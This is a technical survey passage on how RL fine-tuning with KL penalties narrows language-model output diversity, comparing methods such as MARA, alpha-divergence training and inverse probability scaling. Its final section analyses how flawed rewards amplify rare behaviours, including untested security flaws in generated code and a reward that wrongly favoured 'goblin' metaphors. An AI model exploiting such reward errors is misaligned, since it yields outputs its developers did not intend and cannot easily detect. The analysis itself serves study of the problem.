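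The condition for two answers to be equally likely also suggests a remedy. GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the rewards so that the condition holds for all good answers at once. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), first sets a threshold above which an answer counts as good. Among the good answers in each batch of samples, it picks the one with the highest probability under the reference, z, as an anchor. It then replaces the reward of every good answer y with

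r(z) + β · ( ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y) ).

Answers below the threshold keep their original rewards. When we put the new reward into the formula for π*, π_ref(y) cancels, so every good answer gets the same probability. At β = 0.001, the adjustment adds only 0.007 to the reward of a good answer that is a thousand times less likely than the anchor under the reference model.

In the simplest test, GX-Chen and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer that was either 1 or 2, and trained it with several values of β and several random seeds. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted, and anything else earned 0. With the ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving a single answer in all but one run, usually 1, which the reference model already favored. With MARA, the model gave the two answers about equally often in many runs and got the format right just as reliably.

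They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a reward model and compared MARA with GRPO and RLOO, a related method that measures each sample's reward against the average of the others. The table shows the results on a set of creative questions. The second reward comes from a reward model not used in training.

| Model | Training reward | Second reward | Variety of phrases | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
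|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA scored highest on the second reward, variety of phrasing and number of distinct kinds of answer. RLOO reached a higher training reward. The untrained model had the greatest variety of meaning, and MARA did no better on that measure than the other trained models. The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the lead of MARA's forward version is large enough to suggest a real difference.

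In drug discovery, the team added MARA to REINVENT, an established method for tuning a model that generates molecules as text. The reward combined predicted binding strength with ease of synthesis. MARA found more unique high-reward molecules than REINVENT alone in all four comparisons, but the difference was statistically significant in only two. In one comparison, MARA found 6,834 of these molecules and REINVENT found 6,569, but MARA's covered fewer structurally distinct groups (59 against 67).

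These results are probably mixed because MARA makes individual strings equally likely, whereas people care about kinds of answer. A correct proof with pointless extra steps is still correct, and there are far more ways to pad a proof than to write it concisely. The exact MARA target therefore has the same weakness as the uniform prior in DPO without a reference, but only among answers that pass the threshold. Limiting length and penalizing padding in the reward would reduce the problem.

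### Separate weights for entropy and the reference

A gentler change flattens the reference's preferences without erasing them. Jaques and colleagues split the KL penalty into an entropy term and a reference term, both with the same weight. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give them different weights and maximize

E[r(y)] + η · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref).

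H(π) is the policy's entropy. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, the average of −ln π_ref(y) over the policy's responses. Setting η = β gives the ordinary objective. Otherwise the target is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/η) · exp( r(y)/η ).

This equals the ordinary target π* raised to the power β/η and rescaled to sum to 1. In the earlier example, three equally funny jokes had reference probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Setting η to twice β changes these to about 47%, 33% and 19%. An exponent below 1 also counteracts typicality bias, which pushes the exponent above 1.

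Slocum and colleagues focus mainly on conflicting human preferences. If 80% of people prefer one of two answers, the reference model gives both equal probability, and β = 0.1, the ordinary target gives the preferred answer 99.9999% of the time. Slocum's objective with η = 1 gives it 80% of the time, the same split that Xiao and colleagues obtained with an entropy bonus. Unlike Xiao's, Slocum's objective keeps a separate term for the reference, which still discourages unnatural text.

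They compare η/β to a temperature for whole responses. The usual sampling temperature flattens the next-token distribution at every position, which can change which complete response is most likely. Flattening the distribution over whole responses preserves their ranking but can still move a lot of probability into the tail. Suppose one response has a probability of 0.5 and a million poor ones share the other 0.5 equally. Taking square roots and rescaling gives the poor responses 99.9% of the probability, unless lower rewards offset the effect.

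The experiments used DPO with a modified loss, which multiplies the policy's log-odds for a pair by η and the reference's by β. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, Slocum and colleagues compared this method with standard DPO sampled at different temperatures, using three measures of quality and three of diversity. The modified loss gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity in all nine combinations. In six of the nine, it also beat sampling methods that exclude unlikely tokens. Large values of η/β still reduced quality, and the best results fell well short of a proportional split of opinions.

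For mathematics, they drew up to 128 answers per problem from a different Mistral model. Plain DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest grade-school problems, with 128 samples, the method solved 10% more than plain DPO and 4% more than DPO with a raised temperature. It needed 84 samples to match plain DPO's result with 128. On multiple-choice questions, plain DPO made the model's probabilities a worse guide to whether its answers were right. A larger η/β made them a better guide than they had been before preference training, at similar accuracy. So the extra variety helps most when a user can draw many answers and recognize a good one, or wants to know how sure the model is.

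### Does the direction of the divergence cause the collapse?

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) accept the target for pass/fail rewards. They consider the ideal result to be the reference model's distribution conditioned on passing. GX-Chen and colleagues call a target diverse only if all high-reward answers have high probability, so this distribution fails their test when the reference strongly favors one correct answer. The two groups therefore disagree partly about what counts as diversity.

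Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the reverse KL to the target, KL(π‖π*), which KL-penalized reinforcement learning minimizes. This divergence stays fairly small even when the policy ignores some good answers. The forward KL, KL(π*‖π), grows large when the policy misses a good answer, so minimizing it favors covering the good answers, at the risk of giving some probability to bad ones.

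Their method uses α-divergences, a family that runs from the forward KL at α = 0 to the reverse KL at α = 1. The target p* is the reference conditioned on passing, and each sampled answer earns

( p*(y)/π(y) )^(1 − α) − 1,

with a cap of 10. The table shows this reward for four kinds of answer.

| Sampled answer | Reward at α = 0.25 | Reward at α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 times rarer under the policy than under the target | 10 (capped) | 0.005 |
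| Correct, equally likely under both | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, 100 times more common under the policy | −0.97 | −0.005 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1 |

Near α = 1, the method rewards all correct answers almost equally, so it behaves like ordinary reinforcement learning. At α = 0.25, a correct answer that the policy greatly overuses gets almost as little reward as a wrong one.

Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a system that checks formal proofs automatically. The training set had about 10,000 problems, and they tested the model on 200 others with 256 attempts each. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. GRPO without a KL penalty had a much higher pass@1 than the starting model, but the starting model caught up by k = 16. The α = 0.25 version had the best pass@256 of all the methods and still raised pass@1 considerably.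 Versions with α of 0.995 or higher matched reinforcement learning on pass@1, usually with better coverage.

The paper also tracks individual test problems. In the next table, a problem became easy if the model solved it in less than 80% of attempts before training and at least 80% after. A problem was lost if the starting model solved it at least once and the trained model never did, and gained if the reverse was true.

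| Method | Became easy | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 81 | 24 | 3 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 34 | 3 | 4 |
| α = 0.999 | 68 | 16 | 6 |
| α = 0.25 | 26 | 3 | 7 |

These figures support the claim that the divergence matters, because the last two methods have the same target and differ only in α. They are weaker evidence against the KL penalty. GRPO with β = 0.1 also lost only three problems, although α = 0.25 gave better coverage overall. Most of the reinforcement learning baselines had no penalty, so their objective did not favor the reference's proportions. The results also come from one model and one task.

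Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, also blame the reverse KL. They add a loss to GRPO that pulls the policy's relative probabilities within each group of samples toward a distribution based on the rewards. On hard optimization problems such as route planning, this raised a measure of solution quality from 40.1% to 43.9%. But the new distribution leaves out the reference model, so the method changes the target as well as the divergence. Their argument also relies partly on the target being narrow, because they say it shrinks to the single highest-reward answer without an entropy bonus.

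GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the reverse KL's reputation for seeking a single mode comes from fitting simple distributions. When we fit one bell curve to a target with two peaks, minimizing the reverse KL places the curve on one peak, while minimizing the forward KL stretches it over both. A model flexible enough to reproduce both peaks can bring either divergence to zero, so the two directions give the same answer. In the first version of their paper, they concluded that coverage depends mainly on the strength of the penalty, the rewards and the reference probabilities. In the final version, they say more cautiously that the penalty affects both the shape of the target and the divergence that training minimizes.

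Using the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), as the penalty doesn't make training minimize a forward KL to the target. They also prove that, in general, the resulting gradient is not the gradient of a forward KL from any fixed distribution, so forward KL's tendency to cover every mode doesn't carry over to a forward-KL penalty.

A language model may not be flexible enough to match the reference model conditioned on passing the check. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* cites examples of simple checks for which no standard language model can do so. To keep correct answers in the same proportions as the reference, the model must compute at every token how often each continuation would pass, which is harder than memorizing one correct answer and repeating it.

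### Does expected reward cause it?

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the expected reward itself. They study a policy that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes, with a separate adjustable score for each, and follow the exact gradient of the expected reward. The log-odds between outcomes i and j then change at the rate

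p_i · A_i − p_j · A_j,

where p is an outcome's current probability and A is its reward minus the policy's average reward. If two outcomes are equally good, the likelier one gets the larger update, which makes it likelier still. This is why two correct answers that started at 2 to 1 in an earlier example reached 14 to 1 by the time the policy was 99% accurate. If training continues to 99.9%, the ratio passes 40 to 1.

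Sinha and colleagues correct this by dividing each reward by the outcome's frequency in its group of samples. In a group of 16 with 12 copies of one correct answer and 2 of another, each copy of the common answer gets 1.33 and each copy of the rare one gets 8, so both answers get 16 in total. The exact solution gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. This works well when wrong answers get zero reward. With graded rewards, it can favor poor answers, since a thousand of them worth 0.1 each would together get 99% of the probability and a single excellent answer worth 1 would get the rest.

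They tested the method on reasoning puzzles with a known, finite set of valid answers, training a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model with a KL penalty. The table shows the share of valid answers that each trained policy found.

| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical formulas | 9.5% | 60.7% |

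The gains are large, but they depend on detecting when two samples have the same outcome. If all 16 responses in a group count as different, each has a frequency of 1/16, so the method scales them all equally. With groups of only four, the method found 17.6% of the causal graphs, hardly more than GRPO.

Its results on molecules are harder to interpret. Sinha and colleagues report that on one task, REINVENT found a single molecule above a reward of 0.80 in 5,000 evaluations, while their method found 1,478. In GX-Chen's tests on a task of the same name, REINVENT found its first hundred such molecules in about 1,400 evaluations. The settings must have differed, and the baseline in Sinha's later study may have been unusually weak.

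Sinha and colleagues say their equation holds with or without a KL penalty, but their proof includes only the reward. With the penalty, A also includes −β · ln(π/π_ref), and among policies that give every outcome some probability, the gradient is zero only at π*. If only two equally good answers remain, their log-odds drift back toward the reference's at a rate proportional to β and to the product of the two probabilities. When β is small and one answer is nearly gone, training may end long before the log-odds return to the reference's. Collapse is therefore not inevitable under the penalized objective, but the feedback they describe can still cause it.

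### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something different about equally rewarded answers. If the target is responsible for the lost variety, their proportions should stay as they were under the reference. If the reverse KL is responsible, changing the divergence without changing the target should restore variety, and a more flexible model should collapse less. If the feedback is responsible, even a model that can represent the target exactly should end up less varied than the target, and the less likely answer should sometimes become dominant by chance.

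Feedback explains the results of the test with 1 and 2 better than a narrow target does. Nearly every ordinary run settled on one answer, whereas the exact solution would have kept both in the reference's proportions. A few runs apparently settled on 2, the less likely answer, even though the target never favors it. The model's limits can't easily explain the results either, since any language model can split its probability between two digits. But the target evidently matters too, because MARA, which changes only the rewards, often preserved both answers.

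A fall in pass@k below the reference also points away from the target. With a pass/fail reward, π* raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so its pass@k on a prompt can't be lower than the reference's for any k. The 24 problems that GRPO lost in Lean therefore need another explanation. (They were test problems, for which the formula makes no direct prediction, and GRPO had no penalty in that run.)

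The clearest test so far is a toy problem in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that is small enough to compute exactly. A model writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three and passes if the first and last match. In one version, the model sees only the previous token, so it can't reproduce the target distribution. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat one token three times. At β = 0.01, it put 99.6% on one of them, although the target gives substantial probability to all nine passing sequences.

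The paper attributes this collapse to the model's limits, but those limits can't explain the final drop from three sequences to one. The limited model could choose any first token and repeat it, which would always pass and keep all three sequences. Such a policy can be closer to the reference than a single-sequence policy, and would then score higher under the penalized objective. Gradient training evidently did not produce it. The model's limits do restrict variety beyond those three sequences. The version of this model that best covers the target, as measured by forward KL, passes only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the reference.

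Exact gradient training still collapsed at small β when the model could see both earlier tokens and so could represent the target. Neither sampling noise nor a limited model can explain the collapse in that experiment, which leaves the path of training as the cause, as Sinha's account would suggest. But Slocum's results show that this can't be the only cause of lost variety, because DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs and gets no feedback from the policy's own samples.

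Nobody has separated the causes this cleanly in a large model. One test would be to train a policy with a divergence that favors coverage until it produces many kinds of correct answer, then continue training with the reverse KL to the same target. If the variety disappears, the narrow policy is probably what the reverse KL favors among those the model can represent. If the variety remains, the earlier collapse came from the path training took. Kruszewski and colleagues propose a gradual version of this test, in which α rises during training, but leave it for future work.

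## What experiments have measured about diversity

Most experiments on diversity draw samples from a model before and after tuning and measure how much they vary. The results depend heavily on what the researchers count as different.

### Ways of counting variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured diversity both within and across prompts in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. For diversity within a prompt, they compared 16 responses to the same prompt and averaged the result over 500 prompts. For diversity across prompts, they took one response to each prompt and compared those. A model that used one stock style for every topic would score low on diversity across prompts.

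The experiments also used three measures of how much responses differ. The first counts distinct short runs of words. The second converts each response into a vector that represents its meaning and measures the angle between the vectors. The third uses a model that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and gives a higher score when responses contradict each other more.

Two responses can share hardly any words and still make the same point. In tasks with checkable answers, researchers can avoid this problem by counting distinct solutions. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark called ModeBench in which the checker reports whether an answer is correct and also which solution it is. If q_c is the share of correct responses that give solution c, their measure is

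PCMD = 1 − Σ q_c²,

the chance that two correct responses give different solutions. (PCMD stands for pairwise correct-mode diversity.)

The more familiar pass@k mixes variety with accuracy. So does the number of distinct correct solutions in k samples, as two imaginary models show.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a response is correct | 50% | 10% |
| Correct solutions it gives | One | Five, equally often |
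| pass@8 | 99.6% | 57% |
| Expected distinct solutions in 8 samples | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| PCMD | 0 | 0.8 |

Model A comes out ahead on pass@8 and on distinct solutions, although it knows only one way to solve the problem.

### Why poor text can look diverse

A model that often writes nonsense scores well on many diversity measures, because random tokens are as varied as text can be. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore counted only output that works. They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks, each describing an input format and leaving the program's function up to the model. Every model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input, and two valid programs counted as the same if their outputs always matched.

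Suppose a base model writes four valid programs, all different, while a tuned model writes 24 valid programs of ten different kinds. The tuned model's programs are more repetitive, but they give the user ten kinds to choose from instead of four.

The real Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models followed this pattern. On the vector measure, base models were the most varied, and models tuned with reinforcement learning were less varied than SFT models. When Shypula and colleagues counted distinct valid programs, the models tuned with reinforcement learning scored about 2.5 standard deviations higher than the SFT models. Among valid programs alone, the SFT models were more varied by about 3.1 standard deviations. Preference tuning made valid programs more repetitive, but it made them so much more common that the number of distinct ones still rose.

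Which comparison matters depends on how easily one can discard bad output. The tuned model is better for someone who reads every response, but someone who can test thousands of programs automatically might get more from the base model. The experiment stopped at 32 samples per task, so it didn't test this.

The tuned models also did better at creative writing, where another language model rated the stories. The score for a pair of stories is the product of their two quality ratings and their dissimilarity, so high quality can offset low dissimilarity. Two stories with quality 0.9 and dissimilarity 0.4 score 0.32, while two with quality 0.5 and dissimilarity 0.8 score 0.20.

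### SFT, best-of-n and RLHF

Kirk and colleagues made the first careful comparison of the stages of RLHF. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, first by SFT and then by reinforcement learning with the SFT model as the reference and β = 0.05. They also tested best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model.

For a given prompt, the RLHF model's summaries varied much less than the SFT model's in both wording and meaning. The contradiction measure showed no real difference. Across prompts, the RLHF model's summaries also varied less in wording and meaning, but by a much smaller margin. Kirk and colleagues took this across-prompt difference as evidence that RLHF pushes a model toward one style whatever the topic.

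Best-of-16 used the same reward model and was about as varied across prompts as SFT, or more so. GPT-4 also rated its summaries above the RLHF model's. The reward model alone therefore can't explain the RLHF model's loss of variety across prompts. But best-of-16's KL divergence from the model it samples from is at most ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8 nats, while RLHF has no such limit. Some of the difference in variety may come from how far each method moved from its starting model rather than from how it optimized the reward.

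Kirk and colleagues then raised the KL coefficient, hoping to trade some performance for variety. Performance fell as expected, but so did the variety of outputs for a single prompt. According to the formula for π*, the target approaches the more varied SFT model as β grows, so a large enough penalty should restore the variety. Either the coefficients they tried were too small for that, or the trained model was still some distance from the target.

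This finding comes from short summaries and may not hold for longer text. When the researchers tested the models on general instructions, they found no meaningful difference in diversity. They suspected that their measures were the reason, because these suit single sentences better than long answers and can be distorted by the RLHF model's longer outputs.

### Varying β when several answers are right

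ModeBench allows a cleaner test of the penalty. Since π* keeps correct answers in the reference's proportions under a pass/fail reward, its PCMD equals the reference's at every β. If PCMD changes with β, training is not reaching π*. (The researchers measured PCMD on new problems, so generalization also plays a part.)

The benchmark has five kinds of problem: coloring a graph, reaching a target number by arithmetic, writing Python functions, solving algebra problems, and choosing ingredients from a pantry to meet nutrition targets. Most of the training used Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Training without a penalty usually made the solutions less diverse. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, PCMD fell in 14 of 15 combinations of problem type and training method. Before training, this model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way,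 but after Dr. GRPO it did so for as few as 22.

The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, collapsed further. Before training, its eight responses to a Python problem were almost always eight different strings. By the end, the eight responses were identical in all five runs. Only 1.5% of the groups sampled during training contained both correct and incorrect responses, so the policy had very little to learn from.

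d'Aliberti and colleagues trained this small model with six values of β from 0.001 to 0.3, using the initial model as the reference. They compared the results with a replay method of their own, which stores one example of each correct solution the policy has found and keeps training on all of them equally. The table shows two of the problem types.

| Problem | Training | PCMD | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
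| Pantry | KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.931 | 0.825 |
| Pantry | Replay | 0.557 | 0.797 |
| Algebra | KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.099 | 0.207 |
| Algebra | Replay | 0.039 | 0.816 |

On the pantry problems, the penalty preserved the initial model's PCMD of 0.91 and gave a higher pass@8 than replay. On algebra, it left the policy failing most problems. Because replay adds its own training signal, a baseline without it is also useful. In separate runs with two seeds, Dr. GRPO with neither a penalty nor replay had a pass@8 of about 0.53 on the pantry problems and 0.46 on algebra. Compared with that baseline, the strong penalty seems to have helped considerably on the pantry problems and hurt on algebra.

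The reference models probably explain the difference. An answer to a pantry problem is a string of six binary digits, one for each ingredient, and many strings can be right. A model that chose evenly among about 11 correct strings would have a PCMD of 0.91. A weak model could reach this level by guessing widely, which is a good strategy with eight tries. Guessing does not help in algebra. At β = 0.3, the target multiplies the odds of success by 28, so if the reference solves a problem once in a thousand tries, the target solves it 2.7% of the time and has a pass@8 of only 20%.

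For graph coloring, replay gave a better trade-off between accuracy and variety than any penalty tested. On average across the three problem types where the initial model's PCMD could be measured, larger values of β preserved more variety but lowered pass@8, and replay was more accurate at the same level of variety. The sweep covered only one small model.

Leading commercial models give little variety in their solutions to the same problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 of the harder graph problems eight times each and got all 1,024 answers right, but each set of eight contained only 1.16 distinct colorings on average. Even 512 attempts per problem missed most of the known solutions. The researchers could test only the finished models, so these results can't be traced to a penalty or to any stage of training.

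### When the reference is worth preserving

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studied the KL penalty in a setting simple enough for proofs, where planning means finding a path through a network of 100 points. A one-layer transformer was trained first on random walks, then by policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise.

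Without a KL penalty, accuracy on the training problems reached 100% and stayed there, but the variety of correct paths kept falling. The researchers sampled 100 paths for each pair of start and goal, and by the end of training the correct paths for each pair were identical. Accuracy on new problems fell as variety declined.

The proof explains why perfect accuracy doesn't stop the decline. Once every sampled path is valid, each one receives a reward of 1, so an update raises the model's score for whichever valid step it sampled and lowers the scores of the alternatives. These changes average to zero over samples. Suppose two valid steps each have a probability of 50%. One large update might move them to 73% and 27%, or to 27% and 73%. The average is still an even split, but either result is less even than before. Let U be the uniform distribution over valid steps. Because KL(U‖π) is a convex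 function of the scores, random changes that average to zero can raise its expected value but not lower it.

Wang's drift differs from the feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe, in which the more likely of two good answers gains probability relative to the other. That feedback stops at full accuracy, when no answer earns more than the average reward, but the drift comes from sampling noise and continues. The drift should matter less in GRPO, which makes no reward-driven update when every response in a group is correct.

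With the penalty, the probability q of each next step k settles at

q(k) ∝ q_ref(k) · exp( p(k)/β ),

where p(k) is the chance that a path through k turns out valid. (A step can also get stuck at zero.) The rule resembles π* applied one step at a time, but it ignores the drift that later steps will add. Take β = 0.2, and suppose there is one valid step that always leads to success and one invalid step that never does. If the reference takes the valid step 30% of the time, training raises that to 98%. If the reference takes it once in a thousand times, training stops at 13%.

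Wang and colleagues use this formula to explain conflicting reports about the penalty. They argue that it preserves variety and helps on new problems when the reference is capable, but prevents the policy from learning when the reference is weak. In their experiments, a stronger penalty kept more paths and lowered training accuracy. However, all the runs started from the same model, so they didn't test the effect of a weaker reference. The pantry and algebra results fit the claim better than anything in the planning study, but those problems differ in more than the quality of the reference.

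### Does RLVR narrow what a model can solve?

Diversity also matters for whether RLVR teaches a model anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared pass@k curves for base models and their RLVR-trained versions. The trained models did better with a few samples per problem, but the base models overtook them with many. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR mostly makes a model more efficient at finding solutions the base model could already produce, and that the model loses some of those solutions in training.

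The curves can cross, for example, if the base model solves an easy problem 40% of the time and a hard one 1% of the time, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero.

| | Base | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass@1 | 21% | 45% |
| Average pass@32 | 64% | 50% |
| Average pass@256 | 96% | 50% |

The exact target can't lower pass@k on its training problems, so a drop in pass@k must come from training without a KL penalty, from training that stops short of the target, or from poor generalization to new problems.

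A model is also more likely to succeed by luck when k is high. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including the right one. A base model's success at large k is therefore weaker evidence of reasoning than its success at small k.

*ProRL* (2025), by researchers at Nvidia, is the best-known reply. They trained a small reasoning model for much longer than usual on a wide mix of tasks, with a KL penalty and occasional resets of the reference. The trained model solved some problems that its starting model failed in every attempt, and the gains were largest where the starting model was weak. This shows that a decline at large k is not inevitable, but it doesn't refute the view that training reweights what the reference can do. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 tries will almost certainly fail 256 times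 in a row, so no practical number of samples can distinguish a rare ability from a missing one.

Later results suggest that the outcome depends on the training method. d'Aliberti and colleagues sampled 32 answers per problem on six standard mathematics benchmarks. MaxRL, in the last column, gives more weight to successes when they are rare.

| Benchmark | Base pass@32 | Dr. GRPO | Dr. GRPO with replay | MaxRL |
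|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.894 | 0.889 | 0.909 | 0.902 |
| AMC 2023 | 0.875 | 0.767 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.628 | 0.546 | 0.620 | – |
| Minerva | 0.474 | 0.491 | 0.540 | – |
| AIME 2024 | 0.367 | 0.333 | 0.383 | 0.333 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.200 | 0.211 | 0.217 | 0.167 |

Dr. GRPO fell clearly below the base model on two benchmarks and stayed close to it or slightly above on the rest. MaxRL avoided most of the loss on AMC. If one response in a group of 16 is correct, MaxRL gives it 15 times the weight it would give a correct response in a group where half are correct. For Dr. GRPO the ratio is about 2, so Dr. GRPO does less to preserve solutions to hard problems. The MaxRL figures come from a single run, and each AIME test has 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by 0.033.

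Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) found in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that self-distillation reduces a model's diversity more than GRPO does. In this method, a copy of the model is given a correct answer and grades the model's attempts token by token. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with each method, both with a KL penalty, to find paths through graphs. Self-distillation did well with one sample but gained little from more, while GRPO's pass@k kept rising with more samples. Self-distillation solved none of the test graphs that required routes other than the easy ones.

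The self-distillation target helps explain this. It multiplies the reference model's probability for a response by a factor that grows with how much likelier the response becomes when the model is shown a correct answer. Responses that resemble typical correct answers get a larger factor. Even training that matches the target exactly can therefore widen the gaps in relative probability between equally correct answers, which the ordinary target leaves unchanged.

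Nicolicioiu and colleagues call the slope of the pass@k curve "functional diversity", but a steep slope can also come from guessing. They report the same pattern on multiple-choice science questions. With four options, random guessing gives a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@16 of 99%, which is a very steep curve. The graph experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers also counted the different kinds of route in 64 samples. Self-distillation again had the lowest result, with the fewest kinds of route. GRPO's count was also fairly low, and it rose when the reward included a bonus for trying different routes.

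Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, saw accuracy drop abruptly late in training with five RLVR recipes, including GRPO with a KL penalty, on models from two families. They attribute the drop to the loss of all but one reasoning strategy. They also prove that a fixed KL penalty can't always prevent this loss, because the best strategy takes nearly all the probability if its reward exceeds the next best's by enough relative to β.

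This follows from the log-odds formula when each strategy has one fixed reward, but it need not hold for the target over whole responses. Suppose two strategies are equally common under the reference, and one succeeds 80% of the time and the other 70%. If we treat those rates as fixed rewards, then at β = 0.01 the better strategy becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the other. The target over whole responses gives almost no probability to failed attempts under either strategy, so the ratio between the strategies is only about 8 to 7. The theorem may describe what training does, but the penalized objective doesn't require this concentration.

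### Supervised training can narrow a model or widen it

Models also lose variety before reinforcement learning. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to choose among options with stated probabilities, such as 70% A and 30% B, and compared 200 answers with those probabilities. They measured the error by total variation distance, the share of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released every stage, the average error rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR, with RLVR adding the least.

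The SFT step seems to cause its share of the increase directly. When Jang and colleagues increased the weight change that SFT made to OLMo 2 by 25%, the error rose from 0.32 to 0.41. Further pretraining had no such effect. A version of Qwen2.5 that was extensively pretrained on additional code followed the requested probabilities slightly better than the original base model, while the instruction-tuned version did far worse.

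This is a narrow test, since following a stated probability is an unusual request and the base models were not reliable at it either. The result also doesn't mean that SFT must reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares models with the people they are supposed to imitate. Its measure is the rate at which two of a model's answers match, divided by the rate at which two people's answers match. A ratio of 1 is ideal, a higher ratio means the model is too uniform, and a lower one means it is too varied.

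The study fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models started out too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With more than about 3,000 training examples, every model came within 10% of the human level on every survey. Training on fewer examples could move a model away from the human level. One model began near it, but early training raised its ratio on a US survey to 2.2 before more data lowered it again.

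On programming problems, the same four models had diversity ratios from 0.74 to 1.64 before fine-tuning on human solutions, where 1 is the human level. The two Qwen models wrote programs that varied more in structure than people's accepted solutions, and the two Gemma models wrote programs that varied less. Fine-tuning moved all four ratios toward 1, so the Qwen models became less diverse.

The paper also proves that the difference between the model's and people's matching rates is at most the square root of KL(people‖model), the divergence that SFT reduces. At 0.01 nats, the rates can differ by no more than 0.1. At 1 nat or more, the bound is useless because matching rates always lie between 0 and 1. The KL divergence over whole responses can easily reach 1 nat, so for long text the evidence comes from the experiments rather than the theorem. The experiments included no reinforcement learning,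 so nobody has yet checked whether a policy trained with a KL penalty toward a reference corrected in this way would also have more humanlike variety.

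## What happens to rare behaviours

Most diversity experiments draw a few dozen or a few hundred responses per prompt, so they reveal little about a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 responses. A popular chat model would still produce it many times a day. Suppose the reference model shows such a behavior in 1 of 1,000 responses to a prompt, and all its other responses earn the same reward. The table gives the frequency of this behavior under the target distribution π*.

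| Reward for the behavior, compared with other responses | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One unit lower | 4 in 10,000 | 5 in 100 million |
| The same | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| One unit higher | 3 in 1,000 | 96% |

At β = 0.1, a reward difference of one unit changes the odds of a behavior by a factor of about 22,000. With a penalty this weak, training almost eliminates a behavior that correctly receives a lower reward, but it also makes a rare behavior the normal response if its reward is wrongly higher. At β = 1, both effects are mild, though even a strong penalty can fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed.

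If the reward doesn't depend on a behaviour, its odds relative to equally rewarded responses stay the same at every β, but its overall frequency can still rise. Suppose a reference model writes programs that pass their tests 1% of the time, and 1 in 1,000 of the passing programs has a security flaw that the tests don't cover. For simplicity, suppose failing programs never have the flaw. The reference then produces it once in 100,000 programs. At β = 0.1, the target passes the tests 99.6% of the time, so it produces the flaw about once in 1,000 programs, 100 times as often as the reference.

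A reward that detects only some forms of a behavior leaves the others about as common as before. If it reliably detects nine in ten forms, each equally common, lowering β can reduce the behavior's frequency from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000 but no further, and almost all the remaining cases are forms the reward does not detect.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward that wrongly favored mentions of goblins and gremlins in metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and staff traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, this reward tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same problem without those words. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin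 mentions, so goblins came up about 78 times as often in them as in other responses.
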